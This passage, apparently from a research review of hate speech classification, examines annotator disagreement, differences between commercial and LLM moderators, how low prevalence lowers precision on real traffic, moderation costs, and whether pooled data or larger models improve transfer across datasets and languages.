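Other research suggests that Americans agree more about hate speech than about offensive comments in general. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment on which hate speech social media platforms should censor. They tested whether Democrats would want to protect marginalised groups and Republicans would want to protect white people. They found substantial agreement across the parties, but participants mistakenly believed that the parties disagreed. That mistake fits Weerasooriya and colleagues' finding that people are bad at predicting how others will react. The two studies are compatible because Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked what platforms should censor, while Weerasooriya and colleagues asked what offended people personally.

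Democrats and Republicans can agree about hate speech and still disagree about other kinds of content moderation. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* reports that Democrats shown false headlines favoured removing them with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for Republicans.

Disagreement about what is offensive may depend more on a post's content than on who reads it. *Who and What?* (2026) looks for features that explain why annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus disagreed. Of the 15 effects that held up, 11 were properties of the text, such as ethnic slurs and vulgar expressions. No annotator characteristic had a reliable effect on its own, but ideology and age had a strong effect in combination. Balancing annotators by party alone could therefore miss some of the differences between them.

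Some researchers give language models personas with different politics, which is weaker evidence because the models only imitate people with those politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B's personas agreed more when their politics were similar (kappa 0.56) than when they were different (0.39) on one dataset. On another, the gap was smaller (0.77 and 0.70). *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that political personas only modestly changed models' estimates of the probability of hate speech.

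### Commercial systems on identical sentences

The classifiers in the noise audit were research models, but commercial systems also differ from one another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven of them on more than 1.3 million generated sentences. Most follow the pattern "All [group] are [insult]" or "Some [group] are [insult]", sometimes with a call for hostility or violence added. They combined 125 groups with every insult and every call, so each group received the same abuse. They also generated positive and neutral sentences about the same groups.

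The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was larger for some groups, such as "woke people".

| System | Type of score | Average for "woke people" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral moderation service | Confidence; flags above about 0.63 | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | Rating from 1 to 10, rescaled | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Rating from 1 to 10, rescaled | 0.646 |
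| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rating from 1 to 10, rescaled | 0.538 |
| Perspective | Toxicity score | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | Rating from 1 to 10, rescaled | 0.464 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Confidence; flags above about 0.40 | 0.417 |

The top and bottom scores differ by 0.53, but the scores are not on a common scale. OpenAI's service has the lowest average, but even that is slightly above its threshold for flagging. GPT-4o's 0.464 corresponds to a rating of about 5, described in the prompt as moderate hate speech. The systems may therefore differ less in what they flag than in how they score it.

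The sentences are also artificial, and some are odd tests of hate speech. The groups include racists and Nazis, and the insults include being "too sensitive", so the systems scored sentences like "All racists are evil" and "Some woke people are too sensitive". The prompt for the language models did not define hate speech, which left open whether an attack on a political group counts. The scores varied most for education, interest groups and class, and least for sexual orientation, gender and race, which most definitions cover.

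The positive sentences are better evidence that the systems apply different definitions of hate speech. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, higher than its average for attacks on woke people. OpenAI's service scored the same positive sentences 0.03, far below its average for those attacks. The two services rank this material in opposite orders, so no change of threshold could make them agree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing slurs against Black people at least 0.86, while OpenAI's service scored them at most 0.14.

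This study can't show which system is right, because nobody labelled the sentences. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

An earlier audit did have labels, and its results look more like a difference in thresholds. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested four commercial services on several datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. On one dataset that includes AI-generated posts, Amazon's and Google's services were each right about 73% of the time, but Amazon's flagged 10% of the harmless posts and missed 44% of the hateful ones, while Google's flagged 41% and missed 12%. A single classifier could produce either result, depending on its threshold.

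### Results with newer models

The language models that Fasching and Lelkes tested are now several generations old. The most useful 2026 study of newer models is Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters*, because it separates a judge's threshold from how the judge ranks comments. They gave nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models answered the same ten questions as the corpus's human annotators, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target.

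Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. For any two neighbouring answers on a question's scale, it assumes that

log-odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the judge − a constant for that step of the scale

Two judges who rank comments in the same order of hatefulness can therefore still give different answers if one is more reluctant to call a comment hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated each comment's hatefulness separately from models' answers and from people's, and the two orderings had a correlation of 0.92. But all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human annotator did. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant, which put them closer to people.

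This supports the idea that much of the disagreement comes from thresholds, but the correlation compares the pooled answers of nine models with the pooled answers of many people, so individual judges may still rank comments quite differently. The models' thresholds also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine applied the hateful label more readily to comments about Muslims than their overall thresholds would predict, and most applied it less readily to comments about gay people, so one adjustment per model would not correct this. The order of the questions also affected the four least capable models. Reversing the order cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two answers by almost half.

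Current models mostly agree on clear-cut material. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four of them on HateCheck's short sentences. Each averaged at least 95% accuracy across the hateful and harmless classes, so any two could disagree on at most about 9% of a balanced set. The remaining differences were systematic. One model, Hy4, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and its explanations often described the speaker as expressing a personal dislike. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

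Agreement is much lower on harder material. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares moderation systems with people on whether a slur is reclaimed or derogatory, and finds kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. The low agreement is partly because some of the systems measure harassment or hate and were never designed to draw that distinction.

### What detailed guidelines can achieve

One reply to this view is that people disagree because nobody has told them precisely what to look for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling 200 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets.

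| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions. This matters for the older datasets, because many of their makers gave annotators little more than a definition. Detailed guidelines led to much higher agreement. A change in how common each label was can't explain this, because the rarer label made up between 17% and 21% of the answers in all three groups, as calculated from the two figures in each row.

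Trained annotators can also agree well on ordinary posts. Those who labelled HateDay, a random sample of one day's tweets, were unanimous on 93.4% of them, although most random tweets are plainly harmless and so easy to agree on.

So disagreement about offence does not set a fixed limit on how consistent labels can be. But Röttger and colleagues describe drawbacks to making labels consistent. Someone has to write guidelines that cover nearly every case (a version of Facebook's leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages), and annotators need time and training to apply them. Someone also has to choose which view of hate speech the guidelines express, and that choice may exclude the views of minorities who have no part in writing the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend such guidelines when a platform wants a classifier to enforce its own policy, and personal judgements when researchers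 want to study what different people believe.

Even detailed guidelines make labels consistent only within a dataset, since another team's rules may differ.

Platforms can give language models their written policies directly, which might make detailed rules easier to apply. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), recent models that received the policy of the social network Bluesky usually gave the same labels. The policy's details may not explain this agreement, because each model kept 95–96% of its answers when the researchers changed how detailed the instructions were.

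Experienced moderators disagree too, even when they work under shared rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke et al., 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions by the moderators of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators had made opposite decisions about the same post or comment. Almost half of these decisions came from cases that involved a bot, often one that had removed something a person then restored. Disputes between people alone accounted for about 7% of all decisions. The real rate of disagreement could be higher, because the logs only show a dispute if a second moderator acts on the case. Trolling was more common in disputed cases than in undisputed ones, and whether a comment is trolling depends on its author's intent, which moderators can't learn from a more detailed rule.

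## The view that offence is too rare for test scores to carry over

On this view, a classifier can work as well on new posts as on old ones and still be wrong about most of what it flags, because researchers test classifiers on datasets that contain far more offence than platform traffic does. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) report in *NaijaHate* that about 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, and they cite estimates of 0.003% to 0.7% for large social media platforms.

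Research data contains a high share of offensive posts because of where researchers collect it. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. Besides using the usual keyword searches, some of the teams that built these datasets collected posts where hate was likely, such as replies to female journalists in Lebanon. The *English Hate Speech Superset*, which merges the public English datasets from this survey into 338,072 posts, includes material from a white supremacist forum and from Gab and Parler, two lightly moderated networks.

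### How precision depends on prevalence

Let p be the prevalence of offence, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N posts, pN are offensive, and the classifier flags a share r of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Precision is the offensive flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Precision depends on the mix of offensive and inoffensive posts, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because each is calculated from a single class. The table shows the results for a classifier with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05 on 100,000 posts.

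| Prevalence | Offensive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% | 0.83 |
| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.16% | 128 | 4,992 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

F1 falls by 65 points from the first row to the second, although the classifier is the same. To keep its precision of 87% at a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%, which means wrongly flagging only one harmless post in 1,200. In the chess study, a false positive rate of about 1% was enough to make more than 80% of the flags false.

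The same formula can be written in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The ratio r/f is 16 here, which means the classifier is 16 times as likely to flag an offensive post as a harmless one. The last term depends only on prevalence. If we know a classifier's precision at one prevalence, we can use this version to calculate its precision at any other, as long as r and f stay the same.

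A classifier's false positive rate and recall may well differ between a research dataset and ordinary traffic. The harmless posts in a research dataset usually came from the same keyword searches as the offensive ones, so many contain slurs or deal with heated topics. A random tweet about lunch is easier to recognise as harmless, so the false positive rate should be lower in ordinary traffic. Recall could fall too, if the hateful posts there lack the keywords that researchers search for.

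Rarity also cannot explain drops in performance between two research datasets with similar shares of offence. For example, Yoder and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on new target groups even though every collection had the same share of hate speech.

### HateDay

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement on ordinary traffic. It used 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Existing detectors had an average precision of 0.094 on these tweets, compared with 0.40 on research datasets and 0.872 on HateCheck's short test sentences.

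The score a random ordering would get depends on how common offence is, which differs greatly between the three tests. The fourfold drop in scores from research data to real tweets therefore does not by itself show that the detectors were four times worse.

| Test material | Share hateful, and so the random score | Average precision | Multiple of the random score | Implied r/f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
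| HateCheck | about 0.69 | 0.872 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Research datasets | about 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.3 | about 1.5 |
| HateDay | 0.007 | 0.094 | 13 | about 15 |

The score on random tweets is by far the best of the three as a multiple of its own baseline. The multiples exaggerate its lead, because a perfect detector could reach only 1.4 times the random score on HateCheck but more than 140 times on HateDay. The last column avoids that problem by treating each average precision as if it were the precision at a single threshold and solving the odds formula for r/f. The method is rough, but the gap is large. The detectors separated hateful from other posts about ten times as well on random tweets as on research data.

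A change in prevalence alone would have lowered an average precision of 0.40 to about 0.01, but the detectors scored 0.094. Rarity therefore accounts for more than the whole drop, and something else offset part of its effect, most likely the many ordinary tweets that are clearly not hateful.

The 31% covers only English datasets, while the 0.40 is an average across languages. Vidgen and Derczynski's average of 36.7% abusive content suggests that 31% is roughly right more generally. The comparison would reverse only if the research datasets averaged less than about 4% hateful posts.

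Tonneau and colleagues conclude that tests on research datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. They are right, and this matters to a platform that wants to know how many of its flags will be wrong. But the fall in average precision does not show that the detectors had become worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

HateDay has other limits. It has about 20,000 tweets for each language or country, and at the average prevalence only about 140 of them are hateful, so the scores for individual languages are uncertain. All the tweets come from one platform on one day, and that day's news may have affected who was attacked. The language models in the study were small ones available in 2024.

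### Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate*, the earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, reports the share of hateful posts in each of its samples, which makes it easier to separate the effect of rarity from other causes. Tonneau and colleagues hired four annotators, one from each of Nigeria's four most populous ethnic groups, and had three of them label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

The team found 1,607 of the training tweets by searching for hateful words and the names of groups that are often attacked. They found another 2,405 by repeatedly training a model, running it on 100 million tweets and labelling some of those it scored highest. About 28% of the combined set was hateful, and the team held back a tenth of it for testing.

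They also built two new test sets. One pooled the tweets that ten models scored highest, and half of these were hateful. The other was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. The table gives the average precision of four detectors. BERTweet is a BERT-style model trained on English tweets, and XLM-T is a multilingual model trained on tweets.

| Detector | Held-out tweets (28% hateful) | Top-scored tweets (50% hateful) | Random tweets (0.16% hateful) |
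| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTweet, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| XLM-T, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| XLM-T, fine-tuned on HateXplain | – | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Perspective | – | 0.60 | 0.04 |

BERTweet's score fell by 50 points between the held-out and random tweets, but rarity alone should have lowered it more. The odds formula predicts an average precision of about 0.02 on the random sample, and a calculation that assumes the scores of hateful and other tweets follow bell curves of equal width predicts about 0.08. BERTweet actually scored 0.34 on that sample. As in HateDay, the random tweets were easier to sort than the research ones once prevalence is taken into account.

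The make-up of the samples helps to explain why. About 98% of the random tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, compared with 50% of those from the keyword search. The hateful tweets in the random sample were also harder to detect, because only about three of the 49 contained a search term, whereas more than nine in ten of those in the keyword sample did. A detector that had learned little beyond the search terms would have missed nearly all the hate in ordinary traffic, and testing it on the keyword sample would not have revealed this.

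The two XLM-T rows are the clearest evidence that rarity only partly explains the low scores. Both versions were tested on the same random tweets, so prevalence is identical, yet fine-tuning on 4,000 or so Nigerian tweets gave a score nearly 40 times as high as fine-tuning on HateXplain's roughly 20,000 posts, which are mostly American. The HateXplain version had scored 0.84 on held-out posts from its own dataset. On the Nigerian tweets, it wrongly gave very high hate scores to those containing a Hausa phrase for "how are you", because the second word is spelled like an antisemitic slur. Training on Nigerian tweets didn't help much either if they covered only one kind of hate. XLM-T scored 0.03 after fine-tuning on a dataset about hate against Fulani herdsmen.

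The random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, so scores on it are imprecise. But the 95% interval for BERTweet runs from about 0.30 to 0.38, so chance can't explain a gap as wide as the one between the two versions of XLM-T.

### Errors that rarity does not explain

In HateDay, the detectors often ranked merely offensive tweets as hateful. This weakness can look minor in a research dataset. In the Nigerian keyword sample, hateful tweets outnumbered offensive ones by about two to one, but in the random sample, which reflects ordinary traffic, there were ten offensive tweets for every hateful one. Suppose a detector catches every hateful tweet and wrongly flags a fifth of the offensive ones but no neutral ones. Its precision would be about 91% in the keyword sample and 33% in the random one, even though it mistakes offensive tweets for hateful ones at the same rate in both.

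A larger follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day in September 2022 under Twitter's policy at the time and found that 0.29% were hateful. The difference from HateDay's 0.7% may be partly due to the definition. At this lower rate, the precision of the classifier with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05 would fall from 10% to about 4%. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best detectors scored as most hateful, 38% on average were offensive without attacking a protected group. Other false alarms quoted hate or mentioned it without endorsing it.

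The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than those in HateDay, without giving it any labelled examples. It caught a large share of the hate only with very low precision. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so this result doesn't show what current ones could do, but it suggests the problem wasn't confined to small models.

The detectors tested in HateDay also missed hate against political targets. Research datasets often emphasise different groups from the ones people attack most in real traffic. Detection worked better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled research data was not significantly linked to performance.

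Both results deserve some caution because they cover only eight languages. If each language counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.95. A correlation with data volume would need to be about 0.7 to reach statistical significance, so a moderate benefit from more data could easily have gone undetected.

The amount of labelled data may still be a poor guide, as Arabic shows. The 2024 survey counted 478,326 labelled Arabic posts, more than for any language except English and nearly 19 times as many as for French. But 403,688 of them come from a single dataset of Jordanian tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues found that Egypt, Algeria and Iraq are underrepresented. Detectors in the 2026 study did particularly badly on non-European languages. They also did worse on English than on several other European languages, although English has the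 most labelled data.

### The cost of human review

If most of a detector's flags are wrong, a platform can't safely delete posts automatically, but it can have moderators check the highest-scoring posts. The detector then only has to rank posts well enough to keep the number of posts they check manageable.

In HateDay, moderators would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. If hate makes up 0.7% of tweets, about one in 18 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. There were 375 million public tweets on the day studied, so moderators would have had to review at least 37.5 million.

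In the Nigerian data, the returns from reviewing more tweets diminish quickly. Reviewing the top 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. At the measured prevalence, that is about 900 hateful tweets, or one in every ten reviewed. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 76%, but the additional 83,000 or so reviews would find only about 240 more hateful tweets, roughly one in 345. These estimates rest on the same 49 examples, so the true share caught by reviewing the top 1% could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

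Tonneau and colleagues presented the cost more favourably in 2026 by counting how many people see hate instead of how many hateful posts there are. In their data, half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. They simulated a queue that ranked each tweet by its hate score and its engagement in the first ten minutes, which they used as a proxy for views. A widely shared tweet would therefore reach a moderator before one that nobody had noticed.

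With the numbers of moderators that Twitter reported, this system would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. For English, preventing 80% of it would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. For German, it would have cost about $21 million, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under the German law then in force. The estimated cost for all eight languages together was 7.9% of revenue, which isn't significantly below the 10% maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act.

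The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this fairly well for English and German but less well for Arabic, which would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, partly because the detectors are worse. Better detection would still save a great deal of money in Arabic moderation.

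### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's Perspective classifier was the strongest system in most of HateDay's settings, and the 2026 study used its "identity attack" score as the best available detector for ranking tweets. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and is not directly helping users move to another tool.

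Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the system. One problem they describe results directly from the rarity of toxic comments. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any ordinary comment section. Suppose nine in ten texts with a score around 0.9 are toxic in such a dataset. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the odds formula implies that about 8% of comments with that score are toxic, if the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise similar to those in the dataset. A researcher who counts every comment above 0.9 as toxic could therefore greatly overstate how toxic the site is.

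Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. After the closure, nobody will be able to run Perspective on a new random sample or check an old result by rescoring the texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new detectors with it on those texts.

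## The case that broader data and larger models close the gap

Optimists accept most of the failures described so far and attribute them to small models and narrow data. The early classifiers were mostly word-count models or BERT-sized encoders, each trained on a single dataset, and even HateDay tested only small language models. If that is the cause, classifiers should work on new material once they are trained on a wider range of text or built on models that represent language better.

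Researchers have tried three remedies. The simplest is to pool many datasets, since a misleading cue in one is usually missing from the others. In the earlier word-count example, "football" appeared in 90 of 5,000 abusive tweets and 10 of 10,000 harmless ones. Adding 50,000 abusive tweets, 100 of them with the word, and 100,000 harmless ones, 500 of them with it, would bring the rates to 0.35% of abusive tweets and 0.46% of harmless ones. The model would then no longer treat "football" as a sign of abuse.

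Another remedy is to fine-tune a large language model, which has already learned from its training text that "Black" can refer to a chess player. The labelled posts are then needed only to teach it what counts as offensive. Alternatively, a platform can give the model its written policy along with each post. When the rules change, the platform edits the policy instead of labelling thousands of posts and retraining the model.

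### Pooling datasets

According to *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024) built GenOffense, an English benchmark for offensive language, and used it to show that models trained on a single dataset generalise poorly. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) tested whether pooling datasets helps. They gathered 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets, removed near-duplicates and reduced the labels to "hate" and "not hate". In OLID, for example, they counted offensive tweets as hate only if the tweets were aimed at a group.

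A pool of datasets is both larger and more varied than any of its parts. To separate the two effects, Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained each of four BERT-sized models three times: on the single dataset that gave the best average score, on a mixed sample of the same size from the pool, and on the whole pool of about 58,000 training tweets. Comparing the single dataset with the mixed sample shows the effect of variety, and comparing the mixed sample with the whole pool shows the effect of size. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over the test portions of 12 datasets, and scores on a small set of new tweets.

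| Model and test | Best single dataset | Small mixed sample | Whole pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTweet, 12 datasets | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TimeLMs, 12 datasets | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa, 12 datasets | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BERT, 12 datasets | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| BERTweet, new tweets | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TimeLMs, new tweets | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, new tweets | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
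| BERT, new tweets | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

On the 12 datasets, more varied training data added between 3 and 10 points. Increasing the amount of data added about 7 more points for three of the models but only 1.5 for BERTweet, whose small sample, at about 5,300 tweets, was larger than the other models' small samples.

The benefit of training on varied data depends heavily on one test set, a collection about prejudice against East Asians in which 746 of the 767 test tweets are hateful. Models trained on a single dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.20 on it, and those trained on the mixed sample about 0.5, which is roughly what flagging every tweet would score. Without this test set, the benefit disappears for TimeLMs and RoBERTa and shrinks to about 2 points for BERT and 7.5 for BERTweet. The mixed sample was also half hateful by design, so some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from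 the models flagging more tweets.

A more basic objection is that the pooled models had trained on tweets from all 12 datasets. Their scores show that one model can learn 12 datasets at once, but they don't show how well it handles a dataset it hasn't seen. The new tweets are a better test. Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected them on International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022, and an expert labelled them. On these tweets, models trained on the whole pool beat those trained on the best single dataset by at most 4 points, compared with 10 to 12 points on the original 12 datasets.

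The small mixed sample did much better than either. Antypas and Camacho-Collados attribute this to its balance of hateful and harmless tweets, which is plausible, since less than a third of the whole pool is hateful. But the new set contains only 20 hateful tweets and 151 harmless ones, so classifying one more or one fewer hateful tweet correctly changes the recall for hateful tweets by 5 points.

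### Fine-tuning large language models

The best evidence for larger models comes from implicit hate, where classifiers can't rely on slurs. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, as BERT does. The newer ones are larger than BERT, were trained on far more text, and had extra training to place texts with similar meanings close together. Cheremetiev and colleagues added a small classification layer to each model and fine-tuned it on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from American extremist groups, then tested it on three other datasets: SBIC (social media posts that imply a bias or stereotype), DynaHate (posts people wrote to fool a classifier) and ToxiGen (statements written by a language model).

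The table compares the largest embedding model, NV-Embed, with LAHN, an earlier system built on RoBERTa. The last column shows NV-Embed's scores after training on the test dataset itself.

| Test dataset | LAHN, trained on Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the test dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
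| SBIC | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DynaHate | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ToxiGen | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

NV-Embed and LAHN are almost level on their own dataset, but NV-Embed is 13 to 23 points better on the others. The study's headline figure of 20 points is the gain on ToxiGen. On SBIC and DynaHate, other earlier systems had beaten LAHN, and NV-Embed beat the best of them by about 9 points. The remaining gap is 2 points on ToxiGen, 10 on SBIC and 18 on DynaHate. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the published training details of the embedding models and found no mention of these datasets.

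Larger embedding models transferred better. The smallest, E5, has 560 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and NV-Embed has 7 billion. Replacing E5 with NV-Embed raised the score by less than 2 points on the home dataset, but by about 14 on DynaHate and ToxiGen. Testing only on the home dataset would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the larger model.

Size alone isn't enough, though. Cheremetiev and colleagues also fine-tuned three ordinary language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3, scored 0.78 on the home dataset, 0.60 on SBIC and 0.54 on DynaHate, no better than the older BERT systems. NV-Embed is a retrained version of Mistral 7B, a model of similar size and kind, so the extra training probably explains much of its advantage.

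Results also depend on the direction of transfer. A classification layer trained on SBIC, on top of a fixed NV-Embed model, scored 0.86 on SBIC but 0.64 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. A layer trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus scored 0.80 on that corpus.

Edman and colleagues combined pooling with a larger model. They converted their 36 English datasets into about 650,000 question-and-answer examples, with questions such as whether a text "should be classified as hateful". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on all of these examples and called the result HIPPO. Because each question names its category, the model can in principle answer questions about labels that were not in its training data. This is the idea behind instruction-tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow new ones.

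The useful comparison is between Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning, HIPPO trained without the test dataset, and HIPPO trained on all the datasets. The first five rows of the table cover yes-or-no detection tasks.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Test dataset left out | Test dataset included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misogyny (AMI) | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Offensive or not (OffensEval) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
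| Hateful or offensive (HASOC) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Hate against women or immigrants (HatEval) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The overall average exaggerates the remaining gap because some tasks use labels found in no other dataset. On the five yes-or-no tasks, training on other datasets raised the average from 0.67 to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a model whose training included the target dataset. This closed slightly more than half of the gap.

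However, the held-out datasets partly resembled the training data. When Edman and colleagues left out the misogyny dataset, the model still trained on several others about sexism, many of them also from Twitter. Results would probably be worse on posts from a new platform about a neglected group.

Performance fell on six of the 17 tasks after training on the other datasets. Three of those six involve deciding whether an offensive post has a target, which the datasets define differently. In HatEval, a post counts as targeted only if it attacks an individual, and about half of the posts do. In HASOC, attacks on groups count as well, and 85% of the posts are targeted. The model trained on the other datasets had learned the wrong definition for HASOC and scored 0.44 on its version of the task, compared with 0.63 for the untrained model.

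Larger versions of HIPPO scored higher, but most of the gain came by 4 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged only 0.29, largely because it often failed to answer in the required form. The 4-billion version averaged 0.70, and the 32-billion version averaged 0.72. But these models had trained on every test dataset, so the scores don't show how much size helps on new ones. The embedding results suggest it might help more there.

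### Across languages

A change of language is an extreme domain shift, because hardly any of the words carry over. A model that still recognises hate speech in the new language must have learned something more general than a list of slurs.

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, an April 2026 study of English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese, fine-tuned two language models on seven datasets and tested them on those seven and nine others. The results seem at first to show the gap almost closed.

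| Model | The seven training datasets | The nine others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 without fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The small model lost 12 points on the unfamiliar datasets and the larger one only 1. But the two columns cover different posts, so the second score could be high because those posts were easier. A fairer test compares models on the same posts, which is possible for Spanish because none of the seven training datasets was in Spanish. On the three Spanish datasets together, the fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.61, well above the 0.45 that the smaller BERT scored after training on the same seven datasets, but below the 0.75 that BERT scored after training on Spanish datasets.

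Across all sixteen datasets, too, adding training datasets improved the score more than replacing BERT with Qwen did. BERT scored 0.72 when trained on seven of the datasets and 0.82 when trained on all sixteen, while Qwen trained on seven scored 0.76.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) ran a larger experiment in October for *When Does Hate Transfer?* They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each resulting model on all 14. Training sets had at most about 9,000 posts, roughly half of them hateful. The table shows some of the 182 cross-language pairs.

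| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 when trained on the test language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urdu | Hindi | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| English | French | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| English | German | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | German | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The losses range from zero to more than 50 points. Transfer was better between languages with similar grammar and structure (a correlation of 0.46), and somewhat better between datasets collected in the same years (0.35). Each language has its own dataset with its own definition of hate, so some of the losses may have little to do with language.

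Bokaei and colleagues also read posts that the models got right or wrong. The models could detect open slurs and death threats even when the training and test languages were distant. A model trained on Spanish, for example, caught misogynistic insults in Chinese, but it missed a post that belittled women by alluding to an emperor's downfall, a reference that takes more than knowledge of the language to understand.

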